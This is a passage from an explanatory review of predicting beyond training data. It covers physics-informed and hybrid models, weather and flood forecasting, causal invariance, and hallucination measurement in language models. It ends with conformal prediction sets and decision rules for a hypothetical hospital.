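A constraint excludes some answers completely. If doctors are sure that risk never falls with age, the rate for the over-80s must be at least 0.30, the rate for younger patients. Adding this constraint to the posterior from the uniform prior raises the mean to 0.42 and changes the 95% interval from 0.11–0.61 to 0.30–0.64. It also eliminates the 16% chance that the rate is below the treatment threshold of 0.20. But people prone to the condition may tend to die before 80, leaving survivors with a lower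 risk than younger patients, in which case the hospital would have ruled out the true rate.

In a Gaussian process, the kernel carries the assumption, as the engineering benchmark showed. For neural networks, a common device is a penalty for breaking a known equation. *VERaiPHY* (2026) gives the loss of such a *physics-informed* network as

L = L_data + λ L_phys,

where L_phys measures how badly the network's output violates the equation and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Computing the violation requires no outcomes, so training can apply the penalty where there are no data.

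The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. *Applications and Manipulations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Solving Differential Equations* (2025) describes a network that learned a straight line from data between 0 and 1, with a penalty on curvature. Its mean squared error was 0.0016 in that range and 0.0136 across −1 to 0 and 1 to 2, and its output curved away from the line near 2. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) reports a partial remedy. Retraining on points near the boundary where the violation was largest, together with adjustable activation functions, cut the error outside the training range by an average of 40% on three equations.

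Domain knowledge has also helped in some cases. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025), a review, describes a network that learned from the early part of a simulation and correctly predicted how waves in the plasma would die away later. The problem had only one spatial dimension, and the review found no such test in more dimensions. Such cases are favourable because the researchers knew the right equation. In flood prediction, which is closer to practice, Gebre (2026) found in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Short-Term Flood Prediction* that hydrological penalties improved a network's forecasts when training data were scarce.

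### Mechanistic models with learned parts

A *hybrid* model builds the mechanism into its structure and learns the rest. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) tested one on 531 US river basins. Its core is HBV, an older model that simulates water moving between stores such as snow and soil. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, sets HBV's parameters. They trained the hybrid on years when no flow exceeded the level expected once in five years, then tested it on years with larger floods.

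A plain LSTM trained on the same years could not predict more than 83.9 mm of flow a day. Its output is a weighted sum of internal values, each at most 1 in size, so the weights learned in training set a ceiling. The hybrid has no ceiling, because HBV's equations account for all the water that enters it. The hybrid did better on the rarest floods in the wet Pacific Northwest, where some flows were above the LSTM's limit. But it did worse in arid basins, because HBV sends all rain through storage and has no fast path for a cloudburst on dry ground. The researchers found no strong evidence that either model extrapolated better overall, and both had typical errors close to 60% on the rarest floods.

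Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 918 central European catchments from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on the warmer period from 2000 to 2023. On their accuracy scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast no better than the average flow scores 0.

| Model | Median accuracy | Change in the warmer period |
|---|---|---|
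| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV alone | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The hybrid lost less accuracy, but the LSTM was still the most accurate after the climate had warmed. The LSTM also overestimated how much river flows would change, while the hybrid and HBV came close to the observed changes. This is a reason to choose the hybrid for planning that depends on the size of the change, but not for forecasting tomorrow's flow. In catchments dominated by snow, all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy, which suggests that the built-in representation of snow is too crude.

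### Physics and learning on record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting has the most detailed physical models and the largest test of this kind. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected the observations from 2020 that broke a local record for the calendar month, including 162,751 heat records. The AI models were mostly more accurate on ordinary weather, but a leading European physics model had smaller errors on these records at almost all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

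Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in that study gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they estimated the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of a record 40°C and an 80% chance of 35°C, the average is 36°C. When the record occurs, that forecast will look four degrees too low, even if it used the right probabilities.

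Their own study compared ensembles of forecasts for 2022. Every member of the physics ensemble forecast too low a temperature for 39–45% of heat records, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for two AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. The gap was narrower at 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. The AI ensembles' advantage was inconsistent when measured against the dataset that Zhang's team had mainly used.

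The reply explains much of the apparent ceiling on the AI forecasts, but it explains less well why the physics model also separated records from non-records better when Zhang and colleagues varied the warning threshold. Neither study cleanly tests extrapolation, because a temperature that is unprecedented in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and the AI models were trained on data from both cities. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out problems beyond the training distribution.

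### Whether causes travel better than correlations

*Causal invariance* is the idea that the mechanism producing an outcome stays the same when other things change. If a model uses only the direct causes of a disease, a change in how often those causes occur should not affect its accuracy for a given patient. A correlation that depends on local habits, such as which patients get a test, may not hold at another hospital.

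In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to choose a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, the strict set included education and former smoking, but excluded high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and tested the models on a different population.

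Models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the old population and the new one, and their accuracy fell no more between the two. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure, also improved accuracy in the new population. Nastl and Hardt say that this does not contradict the theory, which guarantees the best worst-case accuracy under arbitrarily large changes to the features. The results suggest that the theory's conditions rarely hold in data like these.

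Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the tasks. Many of the features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many of the others hardly changed. They suspect wrong labels or unmeasured common causes. They also built an example in which the causal model wins. A version with one feature of each kind is

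y = x + s·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is the other one, and s is 1 in training. With independent features and noise of variance 1, the model that uses both has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in the new population. The model that uses only x has 1 + s². If the relation reverses, so that s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. But the causal model is better only when s falls below one half, so the other correlation has to lose more than half its strength.

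Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark tests causal methods only if such correlations reverse or weaken enough. Their argument makes Nastl and Hardt's negative result less damaging to the theory, but it does little to reassure practitioners. Nastl and Hardt chose their features carefully, and their finding held when they changed the label of any single feature. A hospital's experts may be no better at guessing which relations are stable.

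### Broad training as a substitute

A model trained on many populations may not need built-in knowledge, because cases that are new in one population are often familiar from another. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that learn from many prediction tasks before being applied to a new table. A table with ten columns supplies 5,120 tasks, since any column can be the target and any subset of the other nine can be the inputs. Performance on new tables rose with the number of training tasks, which mattered more than the amount of data.

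D'Amour and colleagues found a similar benefit for images. A larger network first trained on 300 million photographs correctly classified 55.5% of the heavily pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary network. But the accuracy of its copies still varied on photographs with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. For rivers, Bohl and colleagues cite some work in which extra catchments made an LSTM's response to warming more realistic, and other work in which they did not.

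General-purpose methods also carry assumptions from the data they were developed on. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes standard image networks trained to find prostate tumours in two kinds of picture of the same tissue. Accuracy was 83.9% with ordinary stained slides and 76.4% with infrared images, which contain more chemical information. Removing all spatial detail from the infrared images lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network had learned almost nothing useful from shape. When the researchers converted the infrared images into artificial stained slides, accuracy rose to 83.2%. The infrared images therefore contained the information needed for higher accuracy, but the network's built-in biases, which suit everyday photographs, had led it to a poor solution that might have seemed adequate to anyone who saw only the 76.4%.

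For Hospital A, broad training helps with the over-80s only if the earlier data included older patients, or relations that carry over to them.

### When the knowledge is wrong

An interval based on a false assumption can be narrower than one that accounts for the uncertainty. Suppose the drug's maximum effect is 40 mmHg, but an expert tells the hospital that it is exactly 20. The 95% interval for the average effect at 100 mg then runs from about 15.6 to 17.0 mmHg, although the true effect is 25. The low-dose data don't reveal the error, because the wrong curve passes within one standard error of every data point. Adding more patients at low doses would narrow the interval further long before it revealed the error.

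Ecologists who predict how winter temperatures end tree dormancy can use simple biological models or highly flexible ones. *Hybrid Phenology Modeling for Predicting Temperature Effects on Tree Dormancy* (2025) notes that several biological models predict flowering dates well without capturing the true process, so picking one often introduces a strong bias. Highly flexible models avoid that bias-prone choice but have had trouble matching the simple ones.

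### Testing an assumption or keeping several

The most informative test is often a measurement partway to the target. At 40 mg, the four dose models predict 13, 16, 19 and 21 mmHg. A measurement there with a standard error of 1 mmHg would rule out some of them and expose fewer patients to an untried dose than going straight to 100 mg. Physical assumptions can also be checked directly. *HydroTuring* tests whether a model conserves mass, energy and momentum, because a good fit to past river flow does not show that it does.

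A hospital with a few labelled cases from the new population can also use them to choose among several causal assumptions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear models where experts can name several sets of features that might be stable, but don't know which set is right. One set might contain only the causes of skin cancer, and another might add a symptom. The analyst trains a model on each set using the plentiful old data, then uses the new cases to select or combine the models.

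This works if the best model's squared error is lower than the others' by at least about log(number of models)/n, where n is the number of new labelled cases. Ignoring constant factors, choosing between two models whose squared errors differ by 0.05 takes about 14 new cases, while plain cross-validation may need about 280. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find the better model when the margin is much smaller, though choosing the wrong one then adds little error. The result also requires ample old data and a limited change in the inputs, so it cannot make up for a complete lack of older patients.

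Without new measurements, the defensible choice is to keep every assumption that experts consider plausible. Averaging the four dose models would hide their disagreement. If each model starts with a weight of 25%, the low-dose data shift the weights only to between 20% and 32%, so the average depends almost entirely on which models someone chose to include. Reporting the whole range, 16 to 53 mmHg, treats the models as a credal set and shows how much they disagree.

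If that range is too wide to be useful, experts can limit where people may use the model. Hospital B could refuse forecasts above 20 mg until it has results at 40 mg. For the risk model, the limit might exclude patients over 80, as well as patients whose combination of values is missing from the records even though each value is common, such as young patients with severe kidney failure. Experts can set these limits without a theory of what happens beyond them, but someone still has to decide how to treat the excluded patients.

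## Measuring what a language model does not know

Hospital A can exclude patients over 80 from its risk model because it knows how few of them are in the training data. A hospital that uses a *large language model*, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, usually can't count the relevant examples because developers disclose little about the training text. That text is vast but uneven, so a common drug may appear in it a million times and a rare side effect once. For a language model, limited data means few mentions of a fact or few examples of a task.

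A language model also writes open text, in which many wordings can mean the same thing, while the risk model gives one number. Researchers call a plausible falsehood in that text a *hallucination*. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for hallucinations with questions about invented things, events after the training data ends, obscure facts, and documents that the user has left out. Obscure facts have few training examples, like Hospital A's ten older patients, and later events have none, like a hospital with no older patients.

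### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a doctor at Hospital B asks a language model for the maximum dose of a drug for an 85-year-old. The model picks its words partly at random, so the hospital's software asks the same question ten times. Six answers give 10 mg, three give 5 mg and one gives 20 mg, and no two have the same wording.

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 give a probability of about 0.32. But *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the phrasing. If a model always answered 10 mg but divided its probability equally among ten wordings, each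 wording would have a probability of only 0.10.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, ignores the phrasing. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The share of each group is its number of answers divided by the number of samples, as in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses. For the ten dose answers, the entropy of these shares is

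−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

The entropy of the answers' meanings would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings. If all ten were worded differently, counting each wording as a separate answer would also give 3.32 bits, even if every answer meant 10 mg.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate, because an answer with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of not appearing. More samples take more computation, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes fewer checks.

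Another version, described in *Semantic Energy* (2025), weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small changes to a model can shift these probabilities considerably. Counting answers instead doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the same probabilities determine which answers appear.

### Probes and stated confidence

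A *probe* is a small model that takes as input a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers have trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the network, which *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes as an alternative to repeated sampling that takes less computation. Such a probe also learns to miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. Training the probe on whether answers were correct avoids this problem but requires labelled answers, and the probe may then fail on unfamiliar questions. Both kinds of probe require access to the hidden states, which a hospital using a commercial model over the internet usually lacks.

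Asking a model how confident it is takes little effort. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested stated confidence in six leading models on the task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a figure of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, and stated confidence may work better on questions about drug doses, but a hospital would have to test it on those questions before relying on it.

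Training may be part of the cause. The same paper cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while later training with rewards makes it overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph, first published by OpenAI in 2023, showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

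### An ambiguous question or a missing fact

None of these measures alone shows whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the fact. The ten dose answers might differ because the training text rarely mentions the drug, or because "maximum dose" can mean a single dose or a day's total. Kalai and colleagues connect ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty and leave it out of their definition of error. The doctor can remove the ambiguity by rephrasing the question, whereas more training text might not help.

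To separate the two causes, the software can write out each reading of the question and sample answers to each. If both readings are equally likely,

entropy of all answers = average entropy within each reading + entropy due to the difference between readings.

Suppose all ten answers about a single dose mean 5 mg, and all ten about a day's total mean 10 mg. The entropy of the combined answers is 1 bit, all of it due to ambiguity. If both sets instead split the same way among three doses, 6–3–1, the entropy is 1.30 bits and none of it is due to ambiguity. This uncertainty is epistemic because the correct dose for each reading is a fixed fact.

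This is the formula for splitting an ensemble's uncertainty, but with readings instead of ensemble members, and disagreement between readings is ambiguity rather than epistemic uncertainty. The method fails if nobody lists the relevant readings. It also doesn't suit requests with many correct answers, such as "name a side effect", because high entropy there doesn't indicate that the model lacks a fact.

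### Errors that repeat in every sample

Repeated sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, not how accurate they are. If most of the training text gives an outdated dose limit, all ten answers may repeat it, which would make the semantic entropy zero. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share a bias. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* therefore presents semantic entropy as a test for *confabulation*, in which a model makes things up, and not for every kind of hallucination.

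Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show the difference. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three samples, so the measure works well here. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3. Those ten wrong answers have an entropy of at most 1 bit, less than the 1.30 bits for the dose answers, six of which could be right.

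More mentions of a fact in the training data would not necessarily have fixed the letter-counting error. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, counted letters reliably, so Kalai's team attributes the error mainly to a poor model. Finding errors that a model makes consistently requires an outside check, such as a set of questions with known answers.

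### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both pretraining, in which a network learns to imitate text, and post-training, in which developers adjust it with further examples and rewards.

Their argument about pretraining concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's. But text about little-known people often states a date, so a model that learns to state dates as often as the text does must also state them for people it has no data on. If all dates are equally likely, 364 out of 365 of those guesses will be wrong on average.

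The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items seen once is an estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem states that, with 99% probability,

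error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which is not a useful minimum.

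An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for a model that answers "I don't know". The newer paper does, and it rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, did arithmetic and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai's team found this kind of scoring in nine of ten popular benchmarks. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucination, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

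"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.9. Evaluators can vary the target and check whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it to report its confidence.

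Other researchers think benchmarks are only part of the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the human raters whose preferences guide much post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training therefore rewards a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* cites a similar argument by DeVilling. This seriously limits the proposed remedy, because rewards change the model directly, while benchmarks influence it only through what developers choose to optimise.

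The remedy also penalizes all mistakes equally, although a wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks. A hospital can do it more easily, by setting a stricter target for questions about doses than for questions about visiting hours.

### How often current models guess

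Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000. The firm's *hallucination rate*, as Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 236 wrongly, and abstains on 164. Its hallucination rate is 236/400, or 59%, although 24% of all its responses, and 28% of the answers it gives, are wrong.

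The figures below come from the firm's report on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September | 51% |
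| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy, which supports the view that developers can remove a good deal of guessing. But more accurate models do not always guess less. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, yet when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The firm's evaluation results also include a very small model that gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it did not get right. A model can reach such a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything, so the rate is only useful alongside accuracy.

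The term "hallucination rate" also covers different measures. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day 2%, according to Fortune (2026), far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported. Even the firm's own rate is an imperfect measure of guessing, because it leaves out lucky guesses and counts a falsehood that the model repeats every time as a guess.

Scoring has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues want. The firm's published methodology gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its main index and gives avoiding hallucination 5%. Suppose a model is certain to answer half the questions correctly and has a one-in-ten chance on each of the others. It would earn about 10 of the 15 points by abstaining on the uncertain half and 5.5 by guessing. But a separate test of reasoning and knowledge, with a weight of 10%, counts only correct answers,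 so guessing still raises a model's score there.

### Conformal guarantees for text

Conformal prediction can turn any of these confidence measures into a guarantee if new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. The guarantee usually applies to a set of answers, but a set of every acceptable wording would be useless, so methods for text limit what the model may say.

Mohri and Hashimoto proposed one such method in 2024. Software divides an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, such as the share of resampled answers that support it. It then deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, experts check the claims in a set of calibration answers. An answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence score among its false claims, or zero if it has none.

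Suppose a hospital has 99 checked answers and wants 90% of its filtered answers to contain no false claim. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.72. If the claims in a new answer have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, the method keeps only the first two, even if the third is true. If the confidence scores are poor, the method still meets its target, but it deletes so much that many answers are nearly empty.

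A model can also withhold whole answers. Suppose the hospital has 199 calibration questions and wants the model to answer at most 5% of all questions wrongly. The hospital uses the lowest confidence threshold at which the model answers no more than nine calibration questions wrongly, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. The 5% limit is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, so if the model answers only 40% of them, up to 12.5% of its answers could be wrong.

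*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a training method that uses conformal sets to decide when to stop sampling. The sets list a model's answers from most to least frequent. This works for mathematics, where software can easily recognise equal answers. Two programs are almost never identical, so for code the researchers instead count how many attempts the model needs before one passes a set of tests, but most medical advice has no such automatic test.

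To show how a change of subject affects the guarantee, the researchers trained and calibrated a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on school mathematics with an 88% target, then tested it on harder material.

| Test questions | Coverage | Estimated distance from the calibration questions | Coverage predicted to be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 0 | 87.5% |
| Competition algebra | 83.6% | 0.06 | 81.5% |
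| Mixed competition mathematics | 76.8% | 0.15 | 72.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 70.4% | 0.29 | 58.5% |

The share of sets without the correct answer rose from 12% to 30%. The true loss on the science questions may be larger. Unless the threshold is at its maximum, a set can contain the correct answer only if the model produced it at least once in up to 32 attempts. A setting reported elsewhere in the paper implies that, before training, the model did so for only about 57% of these questions.

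Fayyazi and colleagues call their thresholds robust because coverage stayed above the predicted minimum every time. That minimum falls as the total variation distance between the calibration questions and the test questions grows. They estimated this distance from a few features, such as the variation in answer length and the words shared with the calibration questions. Questions can differ in many other ways, and including more features can only increase the distance, so the predicted minimum may be too high for another subject.

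If a hospital calibrates a model on published exam questions, those questions will differ from the ones its doctors ask. They may also have been in the model's undisclosed training text, in which case the model will do better on them than on the doctors' questions, and the threshold will be too lenient. Until the doctors' questions change, the hospital would avoid both problems by calibrating on a random sample of their recent questions, with answers checked by specialists.

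## Choosing an action when the prediction is uncertain

A doctor at Hospital B who has a risk forecast or a prediction set for an 85-year-old still has to decide what to do. The best choice depends on how likely each outcome is and on how good or bad each action would be if that outcome occurred. A *utility* is a number that expresses the second part. Suppose the hospital can treat a patient, keep the patient under observation or discharge the patient, and its doctors agree on these utilities:

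| Action | Patient has the condition | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 60 |
| Observe | 70 | 80 |
| Discharge | 0 | 100 |

These utilities replace the earlier 20% threshold, which applied when the only choice was whether to treat.

### Expected utility

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest average utility. For a patient with risk p, the averages are

treat: 60 + 30p, observe: 80 − 10p, discharge: 100 − 100p.

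Discharging is best if the risk is below 2/9 (about 22%), observing is best between 2/9 and 50%, and treating is best above 50%. At Hospital A's estimate of 0.30 for the under-80s, treating is worth 69 points, observing 77 and discharging 70. At 0.33 for the over-80s, treating is worth 70 points, observing 76.7 and discharging 66.7. The doctor should therefore observe patients in both groups.

Only the mean rate matters here, as in any decision that must be made now for one patient, because each average is a linear function of p. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. Under that definition, the two groups have almost the same uncertainty.

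The rule depends on the forecasts being right on average. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that acting on calibrated forecasts as if they were true gives the highest average utility that those forecasts allow. This guarantee is modest because a model that predicts the overall rate for every patient is also calibrated, and a doctor who relied on it would treat all patients alike.

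### What it is worth to find out first

The spread matters once the hospital can gather data before it decides. Suppose it could learn the exact rate r among the over-80s. If r were below 2/9, it would discharge these patients and gain 20 − 90r points over observing them. If r were above 1/2, it would treat them and gain 40r − 20. The posterior gives the first case a probability of 21% and the second 11%. Averaged over the posterior, the gain per patient is

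average of max(0, 20 − 90r) + average of max(0, 40r − 20) = 1.10 + 0.32 = 1.42 points.

For the under-80s, both thresholds are more than five standard deviations from the mean, and knowing the rate exactly is worth less than a millionth of a point.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as an ideal decision-maker's expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. By this measure, outcomes for ten more patients over 80 would be worth about 0.25 points per later patient, and outcomes for a hundred more would be worth about 1.2. At the earlier price, those hundred records cost $10,000. If the hospital expects to apply the result to 1,000 older patients, the records are worth buying when it values a point at more than about $8. The calculation assumes that Hospital B's patients resemble Hospital A's. If that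 is in doubt, the true spread is wider and the records are probably worth more.

A perfect diagnostic test would be worth far more than perfect knowledge of the rate. With one, the hospital would treat every patient who has the condition and discharge everyone else, averaging 90 × 1/3 + 100 × 2/3 = 96.7 points for the over-80s, 20 more than observing them all. The gain for the under-80s is also 20 points. Most of the uncertainty about an individual patient is aleatoric for this model.

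### The worst case within a prediction set

The *max-min rule* suits decision-makers who care more about avoiding a very bad result than about the average. For each action, it finds the lowest utility among the outcomes in the prediction set, then picks the action whose lowest utility is highest. If the set contains both outcomes, the lowest utilities are 60 for treating, 70 for observing and 0 for discharging, so the doctor observes the patient. If the set contains only "does not have the condition", the doctor discharges the patient.

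*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rule suits anyone who wants to maximise a low quantile of utility, known in finance as the *value at risk*. The value at risk at level α is the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Simeone's version of the proof, for a single patient, has two steps.

1. If the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action yields at least its worst utility within the set with at least that probability.
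2. Take the action with the highest value at risk, v. The outcomes for which it yields v or more have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a valid prediction set. The max-min rule applied to that set guarantees v as well.

A decision-maker of this kind therefore does just as well with a well-chosen set as with the full probabilities. With α = 0.10 and accurate forecasts, the best policy in the hospital example is to discharge patients whose risk is at most 10%, treat those whose risk is at least 90%, and observe everyone else.

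In practice, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over patients, and Kiyani and colleagues prove a matching result for that case. Their method, *risk-averse calibration*, chooses which patients' sets can risk a miss while keeping the average miss rate within the permitted limit. For a patient with a 5% risk, leaving "has the condition" out of the set raises the guaranteed utility from 70 to 100 and adds a 5% chance of a miss. For a patient with a 33% risk, the same 30-point gain adds a 33% chance of a miss, so the method favors leaving the condition out for the first patient. It uses the calibration set to determine a single number for how much utility must rise to justify a given chance of a miss.

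One test of risk-averse calibration used chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing, with utilities from 0 to 10. Maximising expected utility with calibrated forecasts gave the highest average utility, but it led to no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Risk-averse calibration with α = 0.02 reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

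The comparison partly reflects a weak classifier. With these utilities, doing nothing has the highest expected utility only if the forecast probability of a normal X-ray is above about 54%, so the classifier must have rated most of the COVID-19 images as probably normal. Caution helped because the forecasts were poor for these patients, who mattered most. The data were split at random into training and test sets, so the result provides no evidence about patients from another hospital.

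Outcomes can also depend on the action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the rule to this case by giving each action its own prediction set, such as one range of recovery times with surgery and another without, and comparing the worst utility in each set.

### When the worst mistakes lie outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every outcome outside the set, however bad it would be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution that is consistent with the set's coverage. For each action, this loss is

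(worst loss inside the set) + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. To apply it, let the loss be 100 minus the utility. If a 90% set contains only "does not have the condition", the formula gives 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 for discharging, 21 for observing and 40 for treating. The doctor should discharge the patient, as under the max-min rule. But if discharging a patient with the condition were ten times as bad, discharging would score 100 and the doctor should observe. The max-min rule would still recommend discharge.

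Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the original losses and with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. With the original losses, their method made fewer critical mistakes than risk-averse calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. With the larger losses, the average loss of risk-averse calibration rose sharply as α increased, while their method's stayed stable and nearly matched that of minimising expected loss with the calibrated forecasts. A hospital that trusts its forecasts and has included the harm of severe mistakes in its utilities may therefore gain little on average from using a set. The derivation also assumes coverage for every patient, which the sets in the experiment did not guarantee.

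Another remedy is to maximise the *conditional value at risk*, the average utility over the worst α share of outcomes. If a patient has a 5% risk and α = 0.10, discharging has a value at risk of 100 but a conditional value at risk of 50, because half of the worst tenth of outcomes have a utility of 0. Observing has a conditional value at risk of 75, so the doctor would observe the patient.

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, limits the average of a chosen loss directly. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and must never rise as the procedure becomes more cautious. With n calibration cases, the hospital uses the least cautious setting for which

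(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

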